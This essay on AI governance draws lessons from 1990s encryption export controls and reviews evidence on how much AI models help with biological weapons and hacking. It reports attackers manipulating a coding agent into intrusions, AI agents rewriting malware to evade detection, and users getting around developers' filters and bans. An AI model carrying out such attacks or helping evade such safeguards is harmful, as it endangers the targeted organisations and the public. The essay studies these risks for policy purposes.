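Diffie and Landau think the White House changed the rules itself to avoid losing control. A later administration could reverse a regulation on its own but would need Congress to repeal a law. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, which hated the policy.

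Opposition inside the government had weakened too. Officials had defended the controls in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals came to suit the police, who wanted to read individual suspects' messages with a court order. The intelligence agencies wanted to search foreign communications in bulk, and Diffie and Landau argue that they fought less hard for proposals that didn't help with this. The NSA approved the 2000 rules knowing it would lose access to some messages.

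Court rulings may have added to the pressure to abandon the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but participants disagree about whether such rulings influenced policy.

### Other governments

American controls could limit what foreigners bought only if other countries had similar rules, and often they didn't. Koops (2005), in *Crypto Law Survey*, notes that COCOM, the Western group that coordinated export controls during the Cold War, decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software. The United States kept its own restrictions.

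The Clinton administration then tried to persuade other governments to adopt key escrow. In 1997 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, issued guidelines under which national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes this as a rejection of the American proposal. The Congressional Research Service thought the OECD had neither endorsed nor rejected it, which seems closer to the guidelines' wording. The European Commission was more hostile. In October 1997 it warned that key access could put people off doing business online.

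The administration had a late success in December 1998, when the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, agreed to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied controls on anything stronger. If they had all enforced this, the supply of strong foreign products might have shrunk. But in April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American and British-led network that intercepted commercial communications. European governments that had been divided over encryption agreed that their companies needed protection from American spying, and cooperation collapsed.

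### How long the controls worked

The controls did have some success before they were abandoned. Diffie and Landau, who opposed them, say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Much of that success was easy, because for most of the period hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. The 1990s are a better test, and even then the controls seem to have slowed the spread of encryption considerably.

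The export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption mainly through their effect on ordinary products. American companies dominated the software market, and many sold the weak, exportable version everywhere, including at home. Customers who wanted better protection had to find a separate product and make it work with everything else. The 1996 Commerce and NSA study accepted that the controls may have discouraged companies from improving security in general-purpose software. In *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which wanted the controls gone, still called them the "most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption.

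Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, similarly judges that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users got it anyway. It is uncertain how much the controls delayed that spread, because some of the delay would have happened without them. In 2000 only a tiny fraction of the world's communications had cryptographic protection, which Diffie and Landau blamed partly on the cost and difficulty of building it in.

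Delaying encryption in ordinary products helped the NSA a great deal. An interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether to record a message. If only a few messages are encrypted, they stand out and the system can record them all, but weak 40-bit encryption on even a few per cent of the world's traffic would have been a serious obstacle. The NSA could therefore tolerate a few determined PGP users as long as most people sent their messages unencrypted.

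### Which causes were necessary

| Pressure | By November 1996 | By September 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | PGP was abroad, and prosecutors had dropped the case | A Dutch firm was selling a version written from a book |
| Foreign products | 143 in the 1993 count | 805 |
| Lost sales | American software still dominated world markets | Projected losses of $35–96 billion by 2002 |
| Weighing of harms | The National Research Council favoured wider use | Little change |
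| Congress | First bills to loosen the controls | 257 co-sponsors in the House |
| Other governments | COCOM had freed mass-market software | Europe had turned against key escrow and American spying |

In November 1996, President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list but kept case-by-case review. By then, the copying of encryption software was already a problem and the National Research Council had published its report on encryption policy. Neither was enough to end the controls, and PGP may not have been necessary to end them.

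Commercial demand was probably necessary. Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the causes they list, and without online business few companies would have had much to lose from the controls. Foreign supply was probably necessary too, because without it American companies would have had no foreign competitors to lose customers to. Congress seems to have had more effect on when the controls were abandoned than on whether they were.

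Vermeer argues instead that the controls lasted while the government, academics and companies agreed there was a real security interest to protect, and failed when that agreement broke down. In 1979 the NSA had begun talking with academics about its concerns, and they reached a consensus on limited review of cryptography research. Vermeer's description is fair, but companies stopped agreeing mostly because they were losing sales.

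The final rules of January 2000 show what the government still thought it could control. After complaints from industry and privacy groups, the government freed publicly available source code, which an earlier draft had not done. Unenforceability best explains this part of the decision. But the government kept its licence requirement for custom-built products going to foreign governments. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it also kept advance review of products and reporting after export. Custom telephone switches had a known manufacturer and a known buyer, and national communication systems were the NSA's main targets. The controls that officials kept were less costly, easier to enforce and more useful than those they dropped.

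Foreign competition forced another change within months. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners, and on 17 July the United States dropped its licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

### What this means for a partly enforceable AI control

People evaded the encryption controls for years before the government abandoned them, but the controls were still useful to it during that time because most targets didn't bother to evade them. Showing that some people would evade an AI control is therefore not enough to show that the control would be useless. However, an AI control meant to prevent mass killing has to work against people who may be willing to go to a lot of trouble to evade it.

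How much the leaks matter depends on how likely those people are to succeed. Suppose ten groups want to use a model to make a weapon, and a control stops nine of them. If each group has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, the control cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from about 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it cuts that chance only from almost 100 per cent to 90 per cent. A leaky control is therefore much more useful while an attack is still difficult even with a model's help, and could become nearly useless if models made attacks easy.

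The quality of the substitute also matters. The June 2026 order cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's two models because the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The government could therefore enforce the order completely against one company. A month later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models.

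In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. A hacker who had to switch to Kimi K3 that month would have lost a good deal of capability, though less than these figures suggest, because the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards. The comparison did not cover biological weapons.

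The economics are less favourable to AI controls than they were to encryption controls. American software companies dominated the market for most of the years the encryption rules were in force, and support for the rules collapsed as foreign products multiplied. Chinese companies already sell cheap substitutes for American AI models. If the United States restricted its models today, American companies could point to lost customers immediately, and they would have much the same allies in Congress as in 1999. Vermeer thinks AI's risks may be larger than encryption's, but he still warns against controls that set national security against economic strength. An agreement that included China would avoid much of this problem. The Clinton administration got 33 countries to agree to encryption controls in 1998, but that agreement fell apart within months.

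## Proposals to restrict encryption after September 11

On 11 September 2001, twenty months after the United States lifted export controls on most encryption, al-Qaida hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Fear of mass-casualty terrorism rose sharply, but encryption technology had not changed. If officials had dropped the controls mainly because the danger seemed small, they now had a reason to restore those controls.

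The attacks also made it easier to imagine that the benefits of the controls could exceed their cost. On the industry's own estimate of that cost, the controls would have had to save roughly 1,000 to 2,700 lives a year to break even. Counting only deaths, preventing one attack of this size every year would have been enough, but preventing one every ten years would have saved only about 300 lives a year, which is too few.

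The Bush administration could have tightened the export rules without asking Congress, but in June 2002 it relaxed them slightly further. The pressure for new limits came from the Senate.

### Gregg's proposal

Judd Gregg, a Republican senator from New Hampshire, raised the issue of encryption two days after the attacks. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *H.R. 2500* (2001), he argued that the only way to stop such an attack was to know beforehand who would carry it out and what they would hit. He said this required spies and intercepted messages, but that encryption had advanced beyond the government's ability to read what it intercepted. He recalled asking Louis Freeh, while Freeh was still director of the FBI, what the bureau's most significant problem was, and said Freeh had more or less answered that it was encryption.

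Gregg wanted manufacturers in the West and Asia to help the government get the keys, with a court overseeing each search. He told them they had an obligation to cooperate "as a matter of citizenship", and thought they had refused so far mostly for competitive reasons. *Senator Backs Off Backdoors* (McCullagh, 2001) described the speech as a call for a global ban on encryption products without backdoors (deliberate ways in for the government), but Gregg's remarks about keys were vaguer.

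The plan never became much clearer. According to a news story reposted by HITB, a computer-security site, Gregg had in mind a "quasi-judicial entity", appointed by the Supreme Court, that would obtain keys for investigators who had a warrant. eWeek's *Escrow* described a broader plan that would require users to give a copy of their private keys to the government or another trusted party. Gregg never introduced a bill to settle which he meant. In the days after his speech he told the Associated Press that he was preparing one, but his spokesman, Brian Hart, told a caller on 18 September that Gregg had no such plans at present. On 16 October Hart said, "We are not working on an encryption bill and have no intention to."

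Gregg seems to have given no public reason for backing down. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had written to him on 4 October to object. It welcomed the decision and noted that it came after the letter, but did not claim to have caused it (CCIA 2001).

His opponents mostly repeated the objections of the 1990s. *Cryptography Policy*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists them: access to keys would violate privacy, weaken security, cost a lot, invite abuse and fail to prevent crime. Security specialists told eWeek that key escrow would hamper banks and online business. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought escrow would do little to stop terrorists. But in *Efforts to Limit Encryption Are Bad for Security* (2001), he also argued that limits on encryption would make the country's critical infrastructure less secure, because it increasingly depended on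 encryption. Unlike the privacy objection, this one gets stronger as the fear of terrorism grows, because terrorists might attack the infrastructure.

### The PATRIOT Act and the 2003 draft

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October, ten days after Gregg dropped his encryption proposal. The Act made it easier for investigators to tap phones, track internet traffic and obtain business records. It did not restrict encryption or require anyone to hand over keys.

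The Justice Department returned to encryption in a draft bill marked confidential and dated 9 January 2003, the *Domestic Security Enhancement Act of 2003* (2003). The Center for Public Integrity obtained the draft and published it that February. The bill would have made it a separate crime to knowingly and wilfully encrypt incriminating information while committing a federal felony. The Register's *Ashcroft proposes vast new surveillance powers* (2003) pointed out that these would have been the first federal criminal penalties for using encryption in the United States.

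This proposal was much milder than Gregg's. Companies could still have sold any encryption they liked, and only criminals would have faced a penalty. The Los Angeles Times' *Activists Alarmed by Measure Aimed at Blocking Encryption* reported that critics feared someone who cheated on his taxes could get five extra years in prison, while the measure did little to catch terrorists. Five more years would hardly deter a suicide bomber. And once ordinary software encrypts everything automatically, a penalty for using encryption lengthens the sentence for nearly every crime that involves a computer. The department never sent the draft to Congress.

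### Paris, San Bernardino and the Apple dispute

By 2015 phones and messaging apps had begun to encrypt data by default, and the FBI was again asking for access. That October President Obama decided not to seek a law requiring it. According to EPIC's *Obama Drops Plan to Regulate Crypto* (2015), which cites the New York Times, he had concluded that China, Russia, criminals and terrorists would also be able to use any opening made for American agencies.

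His decision soon came under pressure. On 13 November gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris, and on 2 December a married couple killed 14 in San Bernardino, California. Some officials quickly blamed encryption for the Paris attacks. The attackers may have used encrypted apps, but they also used ordinary phones. Police found one near the Bataclan concert hall with an unencrypted text message announcing that the attack was starting.

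In the San Bernardino case, the FBI had an iPhone that one of the killers had used for work. Its data was encrypted, and unlocking it required a passcode. The passcode was short enough to guess, but the phone slowed repeated guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write special software to remove these protections. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other customers and that governments everywhere would ask for the same thing.

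The courts never settled the question. The day before a hearing in March, the government announced that an outside party had offered another way into the phone. A week later it had the data, which reportedly contained nothing significant. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI's technical units had communicated poorly, and that the head of one knew of a company that was already close to a solution when the bureau went to court.

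Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein released a draft bill in April, soon after the dispute began. Feinstein had sponsored the 1995 bill against bomb-making instructions. Their draft would have required a company that received a court order to hand over data in readable form, or to help the government make it readable. It did not specify how, but a company would have had to redesign any product for which only users held the keys.

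The draft failed within weeks. Engadget's *Senate anti-encryption bill is effectively dead, for now* (2016) attributed this mainly to the White House's reluctance to support it in public. Senator Ron Wyden had also threatened a filibuster, and politicians wanted the support of technology companies in an election year. Even the CIA and NSA were "ambivalent", because the bill could have weakened encryption they relied on. This was a big change for the NSA, which had been one of the main defenders of the controls in the 1990s.

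### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American investigators discovered that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest telephone companies in the United States. The hackers collected records of many people's calls and listened to some calls by politicians and officials. They also reportedly reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

That December the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the devices at each end hold the keys, so a hacker inside the telephone network can't read the messages. Officials from CISA and the FBI gave similar advice to the public, although the FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for products whose contents the company can still decrypt under a court order. The government still wanted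 to be able to wiretap, but at least for these users it had decided that keeping Chinese spies out mattered more than making sure American investigators could listen.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has gone further than the United States. A 2016 law lets ministers give a company a secret "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. In early 2025 the government gave Apple one over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups and photos, only on the user's devices. Apple withdrew the setting for new British users that February.

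American officials objected, and President Trump compared the demand to something from China. The British government reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued another that applied only to British users, and Apple is fighting the second notice in court too (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). For almost two years ministers would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed.

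On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the British government had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. A hearing planned for the first half of 2027 will consider whether the notice is lawful, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. Apple questions whether the law can be used at all to regulate the security a company offers. A government spokesperson replied that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has had for years, and that terrorists and child abusers must not be beyond the law's reach.

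Britain's technical capability notice to Apple has had a limited effect. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that in late November people outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection, and British users who already had it had not yet been given a deadline to turn it off. A terrorist in Britain who wanted to hide his backups could also store them somewhere else.

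The European Union's main proposal concerns child sexual abuse, not terrorism. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have required services to check even encrypted messages, by scanning them on the user's device before they were encrypted (client-side scanning). The European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

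An interim law of July 2026 lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until April 2028. Negotiators working on a permanent law had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). That agreement now looks less secure. Reuter (2026) reported on 2 December in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

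The European Commission asked a group of experts to identify ways for the police to read encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity, and their conclusions are due in 2026. When the Commission announced this plan, it did not say it would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy noted. The Commission also wants to fund better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency.

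### Why the proposals stalled

A general ban on strong encryption was never likely because encryption had become too useful. By 2001 banks and online shops relied on it, and about 70 per cent of popular chat platforms now offer end-to-end encryption, by the Commission's figures. Usefulness is the usual explanation for why encryption wasn't restricted, but it doesn't account for what happened to the 2003 draft, which would have cost businesses almost nothing. Nor does it explain why European governments keep looking for access, since companies there need encryption as much as American ones do.

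Probably the best explanation for Gregg's failure is that encryption had played little visible part in the attacks, so he was asking industry to accept a large burden to fix something that had not obviously gone wrong. The emails that investigators recovered from the September 11 hijackers were reportedly unencrypted. In 2002 it emerged that the NSA had intercepted two messages on the eve of the attacks, one saying "tomorrow is zero hour", but had not translated them until 12 September. Access to keys would not have helped. Even a faster translation might not have helped much, because neither message named a target.

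The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because investigators are more likely to find the messages that terrorists didn't encrypt.

The agencies also had other ways to get information. The PATRIOT Act gave investigators new powers, and in October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' communications without a warrant. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly weakening commercial encryption products. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI paid someone to get into the phone. An agency that can do these things has less reason to fight for an unpopular law, and a public defeat in Congress doesn't show how much access it lost.

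Procedure also mattered, because Gregg, Burr and Feinstein each needed Congress to pass a new law, which gave opponents time to organise. British ministers already had the power to act and could use it in secret. For AI, the United States is closer to the British position, because the Commerce Secretary restricted two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026. But such power does not always lead to restrictions, since the Bush administration had power over encryption exports after September 11 and chose not to use it.

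### If an attack involved an AI model

Congress passed a sweeping surveillance law within seven weeks of September 11, the worst terrorist attack in American history, but did not restrict encryption. This gives some reason to doubt Scott Alexander's prediction that a small AI-assisted bioterrorist attack would make governments panic and ban open-weight models.

However, Congress has never had to respond to an attack that clearly depended on encryption. If police found an AI model on a terrorist's laptop, and months of questions about growing a virus, the connection would be far harder to dismiss than any that Gregg could cite. The history is a better guide to what would happen after an attack in which AI played no obvious part. Fear alone would probably not lead to controls in that case, especially if many businesses already depended on the models.

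The comparison has a more basic limit. The September 11 attacks raised the expected number of deaths from terrorism by showing that terrorists were willing and able to kill thousands of people at once, but the attacks did not make encryption any better at hiding plotters.

AI technology itself is changing, so a government could have been right to leave encryption alone in 2001 and still be right to restrict an AI model that gave attackers substantial help.

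## How much AI helps someone attempting mass harm

Researchers can partly measure how much an AI model raises an attacker's chance of completing a harmful task, which they call uplift. Models contain a great deal of biological knowledge, but there is much less evidence that they help people do the laboratory work. Spies and criminals already use models in cyberattacks, though the known results so far are theft, espionage and extortion, not mass deaths.

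### How researchers measure uplift

A model that answers a hard question perfectly gives no uplift to someone who could have found the answer online. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison between people with and without AI, which the first two of these methods usually lack:

- In a question test, researchers put the same questions to models and to human experts. They can easily repeat the test for every new model, but it measures what the model knows, not what a user could do with it.
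- In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, as an attacker might, and judge how dangerous its answers are. They may find dangers that nobody thought to write a question about, but the result depends on the judgment of a few people.
- In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by lot to work with AI or with only the internet, and give everyone the same task, usually answering questions or writing a plan. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them is probably due to the AI.
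- In a laboratory trial, which is also randomised, people do the physical work. This comes closest to a real attempt, but it is slow and expensive.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a question test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large laboratory trial costs millions. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that writes question tests, accepts that laboratory trials are better evidence. It values question tests mainly because they are cheap and easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare. They can also help rule out dangers, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge probably can't help an attacker much. Relying on them for this is risky, though, because testers often fail to get a model's best performance, and a mistaken all-clear could be catastrophic.

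High scores are harder to interpret. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol. That ability is not direct evidence that the model could help a user work out why a real experiment had failed.

### The 2024 trials and the developers' safeguards

The first trials found little benefit from using AI. In a January 2024 study by the research institute RAND, 36 people, from novices to experts, planned a biological attack with or without a model. The plans made with a model were not measurably better. OpenAI's study that month tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

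Newer models soon did much better on question-and-answer tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models.

That spring Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, because the model's improving test results meant the company could no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI and Google added stronger biological safeguards to some of their own models in 2025 for much the same reason. None of the companies had shown that a model could enable a novice to produce a weapon.

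Anthropic has since extended these safeguards to experts' work. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the company mostly tried to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic can't rule out that its current models could help such a user, so Fable 5 blocks a much wider range of biology questions, including many from researchers with good reasons to ask.

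### Tests of people with newer models

AI now helps novices a lot when the task is to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems that could be done on a computer. Some novices used AI models and others had only the internet. Those with AI answered over 17 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for the others. The study's headline figure, that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, seems to compare odds, so accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. On one test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and the others 5 per cent.

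Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but they often did worse than the models alone, so they were not getting all the help the models could give. The safeguards did not seem to be the main reason, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information despite them.

AI helps experts too. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorate-level training planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Even the best plan was not fully workable. This is the clearest sign so far that a model improves on what a trained person can do alone, but the trial tested only written plans.

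### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial to date. Earlier trials had no more than about ten participants. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The group gave them five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

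Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and were trained only in safety and how to use AI. Active Site registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

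The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The other results are more favourable to AI. On growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 per cent and 63 per cent, a significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site monitored.

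After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made people somewhat less successful, or more than twice as successful.

The range is wide because so few people finished. Active Site had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

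Modest help at each step could also compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of five separate steps by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by about 5.4 (1.4<sup>5</sup>). In the trial, AI users were no more likely than other participants to complete all three core tasks, but the trial could easily have missed such an effect.

Participants with AI grew less confident in it as the weeks passed, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

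### Why the novices failed

Many people took the result to show that AI can't replace tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing something. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in November using the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one task that began with choices participants could make entirely on a computer, without hands-on skill.

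Of the 56 people in the AI group whom the original analysis counted as having chosen correctly, 12 completed the task, or 21 per cent. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked in their final attempt. If only those 29 count, the success rate at the physical stage was 41 per cent. The lower figure had made the physical work look like the main obstacle. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

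A repeat of the trial with current models would therefore probably find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published one. The reanalysis had no new participants, so it can't show how many would succeed with better advice. The 29 who made workable choices may also have been more able, in which case the others would have done worse than them in the lab even with perfect advice.

Others doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much of a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, a task experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

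*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues the opposite, that weapons programmes depend on tacit knowledge, on joining the stages of the work, and on building a lasting organisation. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had trained scientists, money and its own buildings, yet its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. The Active Site trial can't settle this part of the argument, because participants did each task separately, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

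### Experts with AI

*We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* (AI Frontiers, 12 November 2026) makes a more basic criticism of this research, which is that most studies look at novices, although experts with AI help could be far more dangerous. The same online magazine had earlier warned about amateurs in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

A trial that tested only novices could find almost no effect even if AI doubled the risk from experts. Suppose AI doubles everyone's chance of making a working weapon, so that a novice goes from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and a trained virologist from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. With these made-up numbers, it would take 100 malicious novices to add as much risk as one malicious virologist.

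Experts may also gain more than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while trained people can do both. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as students', though neither gain was statistically significant. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have managed without AI.

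Experts are much rarer than novices, and hardly any want to kill people, but a single expert can carry out an attack. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

For experts, AI's main effect may be to make a worse weapon possible. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now operate specialised biological design software. This makes the software easier for novices to use, which raises the number of groups able to attack. It also lets experts try far more designs, which could raise the deaths per attack. Developers could miss both effects if they test a model and a biological tool separately, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns.

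No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with physical work in a laboratory. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends trying out designs for such trials now, because they will be much harder to run than the trial of novices.

### Biological misuse outside tests

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used its models for biology that could support a weapons programme. The company believes it is the first to publish such evidence. All five cases involved working scientists who had got around the company's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it does not see the cases as evidence that an attack is imminent.

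The amount of help varied a good deal. One researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning bird flu experiments. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on two of its weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, Opus 5, a much more capable model, took about an hour to write a complete grant application for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

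The safeguards also led some users to turn to other models. A service that resold Claude access to researchers began using a competitor's more permissive model for the questions Claude refused. Anthropic banned the service's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

Nobody knows whether any of these scientists would have been slower without AI, because there was no comparison group. The cases are more useful as evidence of how hard it is to judge intent. A filter can block a request for a known weapon, but research on a vaccine and research on a weapon can involve the same questions. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Thousands worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and most thought their research was basic or defensive.

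Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting would exclude anonymous novices more reliably than it would exclude malicious experts at respected institutions. The conclusion also favors Anthropic's business, since it sells access to hosted models.

### Hacking in tests and in practice

Researchers can measure help with hacking more directly, because both the test and the crime take place on computers. In the government tests that followed Kimi K3's release, the strongest closed models completed the simulated attack on a company network in most attempts. This is strong evidence of capability, though real networks often have active defenders.

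Real attackers were using AI well before those tests. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had discovered a spying campaign that AI had carried out mostly by itself. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about 30 targets, including large technology companies.

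By September 2026 the same way of working had spread to criminals and lone political hackers. Anthropic's report that month covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

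Anthropic also found several hackers it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another operation went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

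The report is good evidence of how attackers use AI but weaker evidence of how much it helps them. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, sees only what happens on its own service, and has to guess what the same people would have done without a model. ShinyHunters, for example, was already stealing data on a large scale. The strongest evidence that AI helped is that individuals ran campaigns against many victims that, in Anthropic's judgment, would have required a skilled team a year earlier. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none of this hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

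Attackers have already done serious damage this way, but not the mass killing that supporters of controls fear most. The closest the ShinyHunters cases came to physical danger was at an energy company, where the hackers claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people, and the tests make such an attack seem more plausible. But the results can't show how many people would die, partly because operators could detect the intrusion or switch to manual control, and because defenders have the same models.

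### Materials, skill and new models

An attacker with good advice still needs materials, equipment and enough skill to use them. The Active Site trial supplied the laboratory, including materials and equipment, so its success rates probably overstate what an isolated novice could do. But its participants could work for only four hours a day and could not study at home, limits that a patient attacker would not have. GovAI thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

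One of Anthropic's cases involving conventional weapons shows how much the physical side matters. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had hardware and some expertise, and used Claude in place of software engineers. It test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

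Models may also take over some of the work that now requires skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can carry out by itself. If automated laboratories let models do this in practice, a user's poor laboratory skills would matter less. For now, models also have gaps in the work done on a computer. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute had improved on biology questions but still struggled to do one common DNA design task from start to finish.

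Laboratory results go out of date quickly. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By the time the reanalysis came out that November, the models it had tested were well over a year old. GovAI wants a new trial every six months and says the main difficulty is finding people who can run one, not money.

SecureBio suggests a cheaper way to keep up with new models. Researchers would record exactly where a model's advice failed people in a large trial, write test questions about those failures, and put them to each new model. The results could show, without another eight weeks in a laboratory, that an obstacle was gone, but not what obstacle people would run into next.

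### Comparing the evidence with the 1990s

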